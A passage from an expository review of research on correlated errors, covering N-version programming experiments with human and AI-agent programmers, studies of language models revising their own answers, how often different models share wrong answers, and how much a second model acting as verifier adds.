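Engineers protect some critical systems by running several versions of a program and letting them vote. This approach, called N-version programming, relies on the assumption that versions written by different people fail on different inputs. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a missile-defence program from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. The program had to decide from radar points whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment, and then ran on a million more. A version failed a test if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

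The versions were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst was right on more than 99% of the tests. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates from the individual failure rates that the expected number would have been 127 if the versions had failed independently. At least three versions failed together on 704 tests, compared with fewer than one expected under independence. Eight versions failed together on two tests.

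Voting would still have removed roughly 95% of the failures. A single version failed on an average of 702 tests in a million, and the published counts imply that two or more members of a randomly chosen trio would have failed on the same test about 37 times in a million. If failures had been independent, this would have happened about once in a million tests, so an engineer who assumed independence would have overestimated the trio's reliability by a factor of more than thirty. Knight and Leveson similarly concluded that the method may work but not as well as independence predicts. Its advocates disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of them had misdescribed it.

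Programmers who worked separately still made some of the same errors because they faced the same difficulties. When Knight and Leveson asked them which parts had been hardest, they gave surprisingly similar answers. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact mathematics, but computers round numbers, so borderline cases came out wrong. Several had to check whether three points lie on a line, which is true if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of these cases. Competent people working alone naturally make such mistakes. All the common faults that the researchers had analysed involved versions from both universities, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

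Testing may have made the remaining errors more alike. A compiler or a few hundred tests will probably catch one programmer's careless slip but miss a subtle misconception. About half of the faults the researchers found involved two or more programs. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the 1986 specification to agents built on 23 models and asked for programs in three languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the initial tests, and 27 of those then made no mistakes in a million cases. Two or more versions failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if the versions had failed independently. Many programs made the same mistake when finding the smallest circle around three points. They used the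 circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger than necessary.

Voting in threes lowered the average number of failures from 387 to 131, though much of that gain came from outvoting a single bad version with 10,469 failures. About a third of the possible trios still failed, on an average of 416 cases, and the worst failed on 419. In these trios, at least two members had the common mistake, so voting removed almost none of the failures it caused. Trios with at most one such member were nearly perfect. Many pairs of versions that differed in programming language, agent software or both still failed on exactly the same inputs.

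### How people differ from copies of a model

Knight and Leveson's programmers had studied subjects from astronomy to management, and their work experience ranged from none to more than ten years, yet their programs still shared faults. Copies of one model have had identical training, so they are likely to share even more. Identical training also limits what copies can add to a discussion. In the groups of five, one member may have known a fact that the other four had never learned. Copies of a model all learned the same facts, although one run may bring up something that another misses.

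People and agents also differ in memory. Vul and Pashler's participants took three weeks to become partly independent of their first guess, whereas an agent with a fresh context window has no memory of its first guess unless it reads its notes. But the participants also had three weeks of new experience, while the model behind the agent is unchanged.

The estimation experiments are also a poor guide to facts that can't be averaged. If one agent reports 120 registrations and another 1,200, the mean is 660, which matches neither the list of people nor the list of bookings. People and models can also respond differently to discussion, even when the task suits it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate helped human judges, who worked in groups of three or four, but did not help weaker models.

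## Experiments on models correcting their own answers

People who guess again straight away gain a little accuracy, even though they mostly repeat their first error. Language models of 2023 often lost accuracy when they tried again. Huang and colleagues showed this with three prompts, which asked the model to answer a question, review its answer for problems, and answer the original question again with the review attached.

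Earlier studies had reported large gains from prompts like these, and Huang and colleagues reproduced them. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, it rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. But these tests used the correct label to decide when the model should stop revising, so it retried only wrong answers and could never change a right answer to a wrong one. Under this rule, even random guessing among the untried options would raise the score on a multiple-choice test.

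The researchers then removed the labels, so that the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. Accuracy fell.

| Model and test | First answer | Revision stopped by correct labels | One round without labels | Two rounds without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
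| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| Llama-2, GSM8K | 62.0% | not tested | 43.5% | 36.5% |

The GPT-4 and Llama-2 figures come from 200 questions per test, so GPT-4's fall from 95.5% to 89.0% is a net loss of 13 answers. Llama-2's fall is far too large to be due to chance. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer on about three quarters of the GSM8K problems, and it changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones.

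Huang and colleagues attribute the collapse on CommonSenseQA to the test's design. Its wrong options tend to be related to the question, so asking a model to look for problems can easily push it towards one of them. On GSM8K, one round of review lowered Llama-2's accuracy from 62.0% to 43.5%, 46.5% or 58.0%, depending on which of three wordings of the request the researchers used. None of the three raised accuracy for Llama-2 or GPT-4 Turbo.

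Some of the gains in earlier work came from a poor first prompt. Self-Refine, a procedure in which a model criticises and rewrites its own work, had improved scores on a writing task with set requirements. When Huang and colleagues reran it, the score rose from 53.0 to 61.1, but the review prompt described the task more fully than the first prompt had. When they put the fuller description into the first prompt, the first answers scored 81.8, and the same procedure lowered the score to 75.1.

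Debate avoided these losses on GSM8K, but it did not beat voting when both used the same number of answers. After one round, which used six answers, a debate among three copies of GPT-3.5 reached 83.2% accuracy, against 85.3% for a vote over six separate answers. Increasing the number to nine, as in the earlier comparison, improved the vote's accuracy but left the debate's unchanged. Huang and colleagues concluded that debate is best understood as another way to find the answer that several attempts share, with the models choosing it instead of a vote count.

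### When revision raises accuracy

Revision helps only if the wrong answers it fixes outnumber the right answers it spoils. Let $a$ be the accuracy of the first answers, $f$ the probability that revision fixes a wrong answer and $s$ the probability that it spoils a right one. The accuracy after revision is

$$a_{\text{new}} = a(1-s) + (1-a)f,$$

which is higher than $a$ only if $(1-a)f > as$.

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports results for Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview on a set of hard multiple-choice reasoning questions. The model's first answer was right on 84.00% of them. Revision fixed the answers to 4.00% of all the questions and spoiled the answers to 2.93%, so accuracy rose to 84.00 + 4.00 − 2.93 = 85.07%. The model therefore fixed a fraction $f$ = 4.00/16.00 = 0.25 of its wrong answers and spoiled a fraction $s$ = 2.93/84.00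 ≈ 0.035 of its right ones. It was about seven times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, but accuracy rose by only about one percentage point because the model had about five times as many right answers to spoil as wrong answers to fix.

The gain disappears when the first accuracy reaches

$$a^* = \frac{f}{f+s},$$

which is 0.88 in this case. A model with the same two rates that started at 95% would fall to about 93%. A very accurate model can therefore lose from revision even if it is good at it.

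If the two rates stayed constant, each further round would multiply the distance between $a$ and $a^*$ by $1-f-s$, so repeated revision would move accuracy towards $a^*$ whether it started above or below it. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) analyses revision using the same two rates and notes that Liu and Meng independently used them to model repeated revision.

Real correction rates probably change from round to round, because the easily fixed errors go first. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 and a Claude model kept correcting errors through a third round, when their correction rates reached 68% and 61%. A stronger DeepSeek model reached 20% in the first round and hardly improved afterwards. The paper attributes this to strong models making fewer but deeper errors. Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of DeepSeek's. A model told to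 check carefully may well redo a multiplication correctly, but if it has misunderstood the problem, it is likely to misunderstand it again.

### Finding an error and fixing it

A model can fail to correct an error because it does not find it or because it cannot fix it. Tyen and colleagues studied these two problems separately, using 2,186 chains of reasoning that Google's PaLM 2 wrote for five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words and tracking objects as people swap them. For four of the five, people without special expertise marked the first wrong step and agreed with each other almost perfectly. The researchers then asked five models to identify the first wrong step or report that there was none. The best, GPT-4, was right 52.9% of the time.

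The models flagged many more steps in chains that contained no mistake when the researchers asked about each step separately, and especially when they had the models reason at length about each one. Tyen and colleagues suggest that every additional check is another opportunity for a false alarm. In the formula, searching harder for errors can raise both $f$ and $s$.

For the repair test, the researchers gave PaLM 2 the position of the first wrong step but no description of what was wrong. The model rewrote that step, with up to eight attempts to produce something different, and continued from there. It fixed between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the puzzle. When the researchers pointed it to a random step instead, it fixed between 5% and 22%, so part of the benefit came from trying again.

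Even with this help, repair attempts made up to 11% of the right answers wrong, because a chain of reasoning can contain a faulty step and still reach the right answer. On the object-tracking puzzles, PaLM 2 fixed 43.9% of wrong answers and spoiled 6.7% of right ones. Tyen and colleagues calculate that these rates would raise accuracy from 50% to 68.6% but lower it from 99% to 92.8%. The rate of spoiled answers is a rough estimate, since the researchers had only 45 right answers for most types of puzzle.

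A model's internal activity may reveal an error that its text does not. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on that activity to separate correct from incorrect chains of reasoning. Given one of each, it ranked the correct chain higher 95% of the time, compared with 59% for a classifier that had only the text. The models' stated confidence was almost useless as a warning, averaging 4.55 out of 5 for wrong chains and 4.87 for correct ones. The researchers also tried to use the internal signal to repair errors, but failed. A system with access to a model's internals could use the signal to decide when to get the right answer from elsewhere, by looking something up or asking for help.

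### The same error in someone else's words

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether models fail to correct errors that they are able to correct. It placed the same wrong answer either in the user's message, along with the question, or at the start of the model's own reply, as though the model had just written it, and had the model continue from there. When the user wrote that 1 + 1 is 3, one model replied that the answer is 2, but when the same sentence was in its own reply, it stopped without correcting the error.

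The test covered trivial questions like this one, maths problems with planted reasoning errors, and harder maths problems with errors that other models had really made. Tsui measured the gap between the two conditions as

$$1-\frac{\text{accuracy when the error is in the model's own reply}}{\text{accuracy when the error is in the user's message}}.$$

A gap of 0 means where the error appears makes no difference, and a gap of 1 means the model never corrects an error in its own reply, although it corrects some in the user's message. Across 14 models without special training in reasoning, the average gap was 64.5%. On the school-level maths problems, these models reached the right answer 88.1% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 18.3% of the time when it was in their own reply. Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger commercial model, had a gap of 41.4%.

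When Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's reply, the average gap shrank by 89.3%, and accuracy on the school-level problems rose from 18.3% to 79.6%. Adding "But" or "However" also worked, though less well. The models evidently could correct many of the planted errors but did not do so without an added word.

Tsui traces this to training data. In five collections of example replies for ordinary chat models, the typical reply contained no words such as "Wait" or "Hold on" that signal a correction. People who write or choose model replies prefer polished ones, so the examples rarely include a mistake followed by its correction. In two large collections of text from reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Tsui then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,306 examples from one of these two collections, and the model's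 gap fell by 76%. Nearly all the examples came from subjects other than maths, yet the model corrected more maths errors, so it presumably learned a habit of correcting rather than new maths.

He also found signs of the effect in the internal activity of two small models. He took the average difference in activity between the two conditions and subtracted it while the model was processing an error in its own reply. This raised the Llama model's accuracy on the school-level problems from 1.9% to 25.8%, compared with 65.2% when the error came from the user. Adding "Wait" barely changed the activity in this direction, so the word seems to work through a different mechanism.

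These large effects concern errors that Tsui inserted, which a model could often have avoided itself. The effect was much smaller for errors that models made naturally. Tsui took errors that three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters had made and left uncorrected, and showed each one to the same model as if it were the user's. The models caught only 4.3 to 10.8% of them. On one of the collections, leaving out the contest-level problems raised the share only to between 10.5% and 12.5%. Tsui calls the result a lower bound on the errors that a model has the knowledge to catch, because a model may miss an error for reasons other than missing knowledge. Larger models might also do better.

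A second agent receives the first agent's answer as input, which makes errors in it easier to correct, and Tsui suggests that teams of agents may benefit from this. A single agent can get the same benefit by reopening its notes after a reset, because it then receives them as input instead of as the beginning of its current reply. In both cases, reading earlier work as input removes one obstacle to correction but does not supply missing knowledge. This would help explain why Song found so little difference between review in a fresh session and a single review in the original one.

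### What reasoning training changed

Since 2024, developers have trained reasoning models, which write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The training usually rewards correct final answers, so a model can learn to revisit earlier steps when this leads to the right result. In Tsui's test, reasoning models corrected errors in their own replies about as often as errors in the user's message, and some did so slightly more often. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B recovered from planted errors in its own reply 89.4% of the time with reasoning switched on and 4.5% with it switched off. Adding "Wait" raised the rate without reasoning to 79.3%.

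A model's correction of an error does not always appear in its written reasoning. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes cases in which a planted error corrupts the written reasoning but the model still gives the right final answer. Another agent that read only the reasoning would see no sign that the error hadn't affected the answer.

In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) compared how reasoning models and ordinary models from the same families handle their own errors. They collected 15,282 responses from 15 open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters and had GPT-4o label the faults and behaviours in each. The reasoning models corrected themselves in roughly 21 to 55% of responses, and the ordinary ones in 3 to 15%. On MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, reasoning models still reached the right answer in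 40.8% of responses that contained at least one fault, compared with 17.8% for ordinary models. On a test of logical arguments, the ordinary models recovered more often, at 24.5% compared with 11.1%. Nyandwi and colleagues attribute this to the ordinary models taking shortcuts more often, which tended to work on that test.

Some of the counted "recoveries" involved no correction, because the list of faults includes lucky guesses, which are by definition right answers. GPT-4o could also see the correct answer while labelling, which may have made it more likely to find faults in responses that ended with a wrong answer. The difference between 40.8% and 17.8% is large enough that it probably reflects a real effect, but it does not establish that self-correction is the cause.

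*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examines a narrower case, in which a model switches approaches partway through a response. The researchers trained small models by rewarding correct answers and searched more than a million responses for such switches. Switches occurred in about 6% of responses, and accuracy was usually lower in those responses. On MATH-500, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters was right in 28.2% of responses with a switch and 66.1% of those without.

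Much of that difference must come from the difficulty of the problems, since a model is more likely to change its approach on a problem that is hard for it. For a smaller Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, the difference was 18 percentage points overall and about 8 points after the researchers adjusted for which problem the model was solving. On cryptic crosswords, the adjusted difference could have been due to chance.

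Nyandwi and colleagues made a similar adjustment and got the opposite result. They took eight responses from Qwen3-4B to each of 250 maths problems and compared responses to the same problem. Responses in which the model corrected itself were right more often, by 27 points with the reasoning version and 8 points with the ordinary one. They counted any revised step as a correction, whereas d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro looked for a change of approach, and fixing a slip is probably easier than recovering from a failed approach. Qwen3-4B had also been through its developer's full reasoning training, while the other study's 1.5-billion-parameter model had at most 1,000 steps of extra training, which raised its maths accuracy by only four points. The smaller model may never have learned to change its approach in a way that helped. In a family of Qwen models that also process images, the advantage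 of responses with self-correction shrank from 30 points at 2 billion parameters to 5.9 at 32 billion, so visible correction may be a weaker sign of success in larger models.

Prompting the model to reconsider worked better than relying on it to change its answer unprompted. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro ran the 1.5-billion-parameter model again on the same problems with an added instruction that began "Wait, we need to reconsider." Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second pass corrected 50,574 wrong answers and made 23,500 right answers wrong, about 23% of each group. At equal rates, revision helps a model that is wrong more often than right, but it would make a model with 66% accuracy worse.

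### Asking newer models to revise

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) points out that a reasoning model has already deliberated before it is asked to revise, so asking it to revise tests the effect of additional revision. The model has already had at least one chance to correct the errors that remain in its answer.

Stav and colleagues tested five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on tasks they had chosen because revision might help. The largest gains came on logic formulas, where the model has to set each variable to true or false so that the whole formula is true. Finding such values can be very hard, but checking them only requires substitution. Revision raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6% and Gemini 3 Pro Preview's from 97% to 100%. No model changed a correct answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of the problems.

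Gains were smaller on BBEH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks that includes the multiple-choice questions in the worked case. The average gain tended to be larger on BBEH tasks whose answers were easier to check (rank correlation 0.65), though the ratings of ease came from other language models. In the word game Codenames, where a player gives one-word clues to a partner, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced about 99% of its clues when asked to reconsider them, and its score fell. The other four models improved at least slightly.

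*Beyond Output Critique* (Rahmani, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested Self-Refine on arithmetic puzzles, word sorting, chess problems and two sets of competition maths problems. Revision lowered the average score of OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini from 73 to 70 and that of DeepSeek-R1 from 69 to 61. In Game of 24, where the player must combine four numbers to make 24, DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 84.7% to 52.0%. Every formula in this game is easy to check by arithmetic, so an easy check does not guarantee that a model will use it well.

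Rahmani and colleagues had more success with a procedure in which the model writes out the quantities, the rules and the kind of problem, then uses this description to produce a new answer. The averages rose to 78 for o3-mini and 72 for DeepSeek-R1. Huang and colleagues' objection to weak first prompts may apply here, since a description that improves the second answer might have improved the first.

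The published counts from these studies give the rates at which revision fixed and spoiled answers.

| Model and task | First accuracy | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy after revision | Accuracy above which revision would hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, logic formulas | 75.6% | 74% | 0% | 93.6% | none |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, BBEH multiple choice | 84.0% | 25% | 3.5% | 85.1% | 88% |
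| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0% | 20% | 38% | 34.5% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, expert-level questions | 34.2% | 16% | 27% | 35.4% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH-500 | 32.2% | 23% | 23% | 40.6% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1, Game of 24 | 84.7% | 33% | 45% | 52.0% | 43% |
| o3-mini, chess problems | 34.7% | 6% | 54% | 20.0% | 10% |

Both rates vary widely, even for the same model on different tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed none of its right answers to wrong ones on the logic formulas, but it did so with 38% of its right answers on the BBEH questions. On the expert-level questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro was more likely to abandon a right answer than to fix a wrong one, and its score rose only because most of its first answers were wrong.

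The claim in Huang and colleagues' title that models cannot correct their reasoning "yet" now needs qualification. Newer models can improve some answers without outside information, particularly when the question itself contains what they need for a check. It is less clear whether this is the best use of the computation, because Stav and colleagues compared a revised answer, which takes two or three calls to the model, with a single answer and not with a vote over two or three answers. Developers have also released stronger models since these experiments, and those models may have different rates.

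### Feedback from outside the model

Outside information can change both rates. Suppose that a model writes a program and revises it only if it fails a test. Let $d$ be the share of wrong programs that fail and $e$ the share of right programs that fail. If failing the test does not otherwise affect the chances of fixing or spoiling a program, accuracy after revision is

$$a_{\text{new}} = a(1-es)+(1-a)df.$$

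In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the correct labels served as a perfect test ($d=1$ and $e=0$), so the model revised only wrong answers. An imperfect test can also make revision improve accuracy. For example, a model might write correct programs 80% of the time, fix 30% of the wrong programs it revises and spoil 10% of the right ones. If it revises every program, its accuracy falls to 78%. If it revises only the programs that fail a test, and the test flags 90% of wrong programs and 5% of right ones, its accuracy rises to 85%.

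A misleading test can be worse than no test, because a model told that a correct program has a specific fault may break it while trying to fix the fault. If the test in this example failed 30% of correct programs and the model then broke half of those, accuracy would fall to about 73%.

This is a practical problem, because a model often has to write its own tests. Running the code provides external feedback, but the expected result in the test may contain the same misunderstanding as the program. *ExeCRE* (2026) examines how often such tests lead to changes in code that was already correct. Its method generates reference programs, estimates how reliable each one is and discards the tests from any that score below 0.95. With this method, accuracy did not fall in the early rounds of revision for either model tested. With another method, ConTested, the revised programs remained less accurate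 than the originals. The paper suggests this may be because the same model wrote and corrected the tests in this experiment, whereas ConTested's original design relied on a stronger model or a person to correct them.

Tools also differ in how much they help a model correct its answers. A failed test shows only that something is wrong, while an error message often gives the line, much as Tyen and colleagues told PaLM 2 which step was wrong. A calculator does the arithmetic but doesn't fix a badly chosen equation. It could have prevented up to 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of DeepSeek's, based on the error counts in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*.

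A model can get a missing fact by searching, but not by rereading its own answer. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 answer 100 HotpotQA questions, which require combining several facts, without access to any documents. Two rounds of self-review lowered its accuracy from 49% to 43%. Even when the researchers used correct labels to tell it which answers were wrong, it reached only 59%, presumably because it lacked many of the facts.

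A result from a tool can go out of date. If an agent runs the tests, writes "all tests pass" in its notes and then edits the program, the note is no longer evidence about the current version. *Looping Is Not Reliability* (2026), a study of agents that repair code, tests what happens when each piece of evidence stays attached to the version of the program it describes. A registration count from Monday can likewise mislead an agent on Friday, unless the note includes the date and the agent knows to query the database again.

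## How similar models' errors are and what a second model catches

A second model gives an agent only another judgement of the facts it already has, rather than new facts, as a database would. That judgement is useful when the first model is wrong and the second is right, so its value depends on how often the two make the same mistakes.

### How often two models give the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and four options per question, they did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On the leaderboard of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, 349 models answered questions with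 up to ten options. The average there was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

Random choice is a low baseline for agreement, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Suppose that models which miss a question choose independently among the three wrong options, with probabilities 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10. Two of them would agree $0.75^2+0.15^2+0.10^2\approx 0.6$ of the time, which matches the figure for Helm. Such agreement can still do harm, because by List and Goodin's theorem a large group settles on a wrong answer whenever its members are more likely to choose that answer than any other, whatever the reason.

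Kim and colleagues then looked for features that predict agreement on errors. On Hugging Face, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same developer and 7.6 points higher for models with the same base architecture. On Helm, a shared developer added only 2.2 points. Accuracy mattered more there. A model one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed with others about 5.5 points more often, and the increase was larger if the other model was also accurate. This may be because some wrong answers are closer to the truth and accurate models prefer them, a possibility Kim and colleagues mention as a limitation of their measure.

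Models from different companies can make the same errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two models.

Forecasts allow a finer measurement because each answer is a probability. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are now several generations old. Each forecast's error was its probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, and 0.78 after Spiro removed 154 questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training. Spiro cites earlier research that found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for people.

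Three forecasters with a correlation of 0.77 count as $3/(1+2\times 0.77)\approx 1.2$ independent ones under the formula for the effective number of votes, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 count as $3/(1+2\times 0.2)\approx 2.1$.

The true contrast may be smaller, because both errors in a pair contain the same outcome. Suppose two forecasters know nothing about any question, and each answers 50% plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 10 points. If half of the events happen, the outcome adds a variance of 0.25 to both forecasters' errors, while the noise adds only 0.01 to each. The correlation between their errors is then $0.25/0.26\approx 0.96$, although their forecasts are uncorrelated. Spiro did not measure individual people on the same 568 questions, so the comparison depends on whether the earlier research used similar questions and the same definition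 of error. But all three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 points on average. The correlation does not measure this shared bias, and averaging the models' forecasts would not remove it.

Newer models' errors do not look more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models pick the better of two replies and compared their choices with reference labels. The table gives results for 400 pairs of replies from RewardBench, a standard test of this skill.

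| Panel | Average accuracy of members | Error correlation | Effective votes | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All eleven models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Large models from different companies were about as correlated (0.42) as Gemini models were with each other (0.40). The correlation between a large model and a small one was only 0.07, which is why the panel of eleven had the most effective votes. It was still less accurate than the three strongest models, because an independent vote from a weak model is often wrong. On a second set of 300 safety-related pairs, the panel of eleven was more accurate than the three strongest models (71.3% against 68.0%). On that set, the majority vote of the three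 strongest models was less accurate than those models were on average.

### Hard questions and wrong labels

Two models may fail together because they share a flaw or because the question is hard for everyone. Kohli asked a panel of nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and the majority label counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. It was 0.44 for models from the same family, only slightly higher than for models from different families. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9% of those.

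To allow for difficulty, Kohli sorted the items by how much people disagreed about them and simulated nine models whose errors were independent within each level of disagreement. The simulated models' majority was right on about 94% of items, compared with 72.0% for the real models' majority. Difficulty explained only 7% of the shortfall from what independent votes would achieve. Kohli also estimates that, on the same items, ten people would be equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes and the nine models to 2.2 to 2.5. This comparison favours people because their majority defined the right answer.

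Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, came close to the opposite conclusion with data from the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used. They borrowed a formula from educational testing, in which the probability that model $j$ gets item $i$ right is

$$\Phi(a_i\theta_j+d_i).$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the model's ability, $d_i$ is how easy the item is, $a_i$ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and $\Phi$ turns the sum into a probability. Fitting the formula to the data removed most of the correlation, and for some pairs the remaining correlation was slightly negative.

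The two studies define difficulty differently. Kohli's measure comes from people, so an item that people find easy but that misleads every model counts as a shared error. Jo and colleagues estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so the same item counts as hard. They show the problem with this approach by fitting the formula to OpenAI's models alone. The correlation among those models became indistinguishable from noise, then reappeared as they added models from other developers. They also prove that a flexible enough account of difficulty can explain any pattern of agreement. Hossain and colleagues instead used the small open models to estimate how hard each item was for the large ones. The correlation among the large models stayed at about 0.47 on RewardBench and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on the safety pairs.

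Voting is less reliable either way, as in the worked example with easy and hard questions. The cause matters more when choosing a second model. If a question is hard for every available model, switching models will not help, and the system needs outside evidence.

Mistakes in the answer key can also look like shared errors. Suppose two models each answer 95% of two-option questions correctly and err independently, but 5% of the labels are wrong. On the mislabelled questions, both models usually give the true answer and are marked wrong, which raises their measured error correlation to 0.45. For two models that are right 66% of the time, the same share of wrong labels produces a correlation of only 0.02. Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the labels and found that the correlation hardly changed, but they used the small models, for which this calculation also predicts little change.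 Wrong labels may therefore partly explain why errors are more correlated among more accurate models.

### How much a verifier adds

A second model can also verify the first model's answers. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters as solvers and verifiers. The nine tasks were logic formulas, Sudoku, matrix multiplication, school-level maths, competition maths, everyday knowledge, graduate-level science and two sets of exam questions on academic subjects. The verifier read the problem and the answer, reasoned in writing and then gave its verdict.

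One way to use a verifier is to have the solver try again until the verifier accepts an answer. Lu and colleagues measure the benefit by verifier gain, which is the verifier's precision minus the solver's accuracy. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right. If $a$ is the solver's accuracy, $t$ the share of right answers that the verifier accepts and $w$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts, then

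$$\text{gain}=\frac{at}{at+(1-a)w}-a.$$

If a solver is right 60% of the time and a verifier accepts 90% of right answers, then out of 100 answers the verifier accepts 54 of the 60 right ones. If it also accepts 20% of the wrong ones (8 of 40), 54 of the 62 accepted answers are right, which is 87%, a gain of 27 percentage points. If it accepts 50% of the wrong answers, 54 of 74 are right and the gain falls to 13 points. If it accepts 90% of them, 54 of 90 are right, which is the same 60% as without the verifier.

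A verifier's accuracy can be a poor guide to how much it helps a solver. When a solver is right 90% of the time, a verifier that accepts every answer is also right 90% of the time but improves nothing. A verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones is right only 89% of the time, yet nearly 98% of the answers it accepts are right.

The formula is exact only if the solver has the same chance of success on every problem. Suppose instead that the solver in the first example always succeeds on 60% of problems and never on the rest. On a problem it cannot solve, it retries until the verifier accepts a wrong answer. The true gain is zero, but the formula still gives 27 points. Real solvers fall between these cases. Lu and colleagues compared the formula with actual retries for 144 pairs of solver and verifier, allowing up to ten attempts per problem. Pairs with a higher verifier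 gain improved more, so the measure is useful for choosing between verifiers even if it overstates the improvement.

### Checking one's own work and another family's

Lu and colleagues had models check their own answers, answers from other models in the same family, and answers from models in other families. Gains were smallest when a model checked itself and generally largest when it checked a model from another family. Better solvers did not gain more from checking themselves than weaker ones did. They were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, and slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families.

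To see whether resemblance explains this, the researchers converted each solution from 12 of the smaller models into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then measured how similar each pair of models' solutions were. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions resembled their own, both within and across families. When the two models came from different families, the gain also fell as similarity rose.

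Lu and colleagues used "family" loosely. They treated the base version of a model and its further-trained version as separate families, and their DeepSeek models are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on its own model's output. Some "cross-family" pairs therefore have a good deal in common, so the advantage may be larger for unrelated models.

The comparison could also exaggerate the advantage because, when a strong model checks other families, many of the solvers are much weaker than it is. Their errors may be easier to spot, and they have more room to improve, whereas a strong model that checks itself is always checking a strong solver. If a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, it raises accuracy among accepted answers by 27 points when the solver is right 60% of the time, but by less than 8 points when the solver is right 90% of the time.

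An experiment on medical images avoids this problem by giving every verifier the same wrong answers. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, collected wrong answers from six open models of roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters and had all six judge them without knowing which model wrote each one. The researchers then adjusted for the fact that some verifiers accept more answers in general and some models' errors are more convincing to all verifiers. Even so, each model's odds of accepting an error were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the error was its own. A verifier that accepts half of other models' errors would therefore accept about 70 to 90% of comparable errors of its own.

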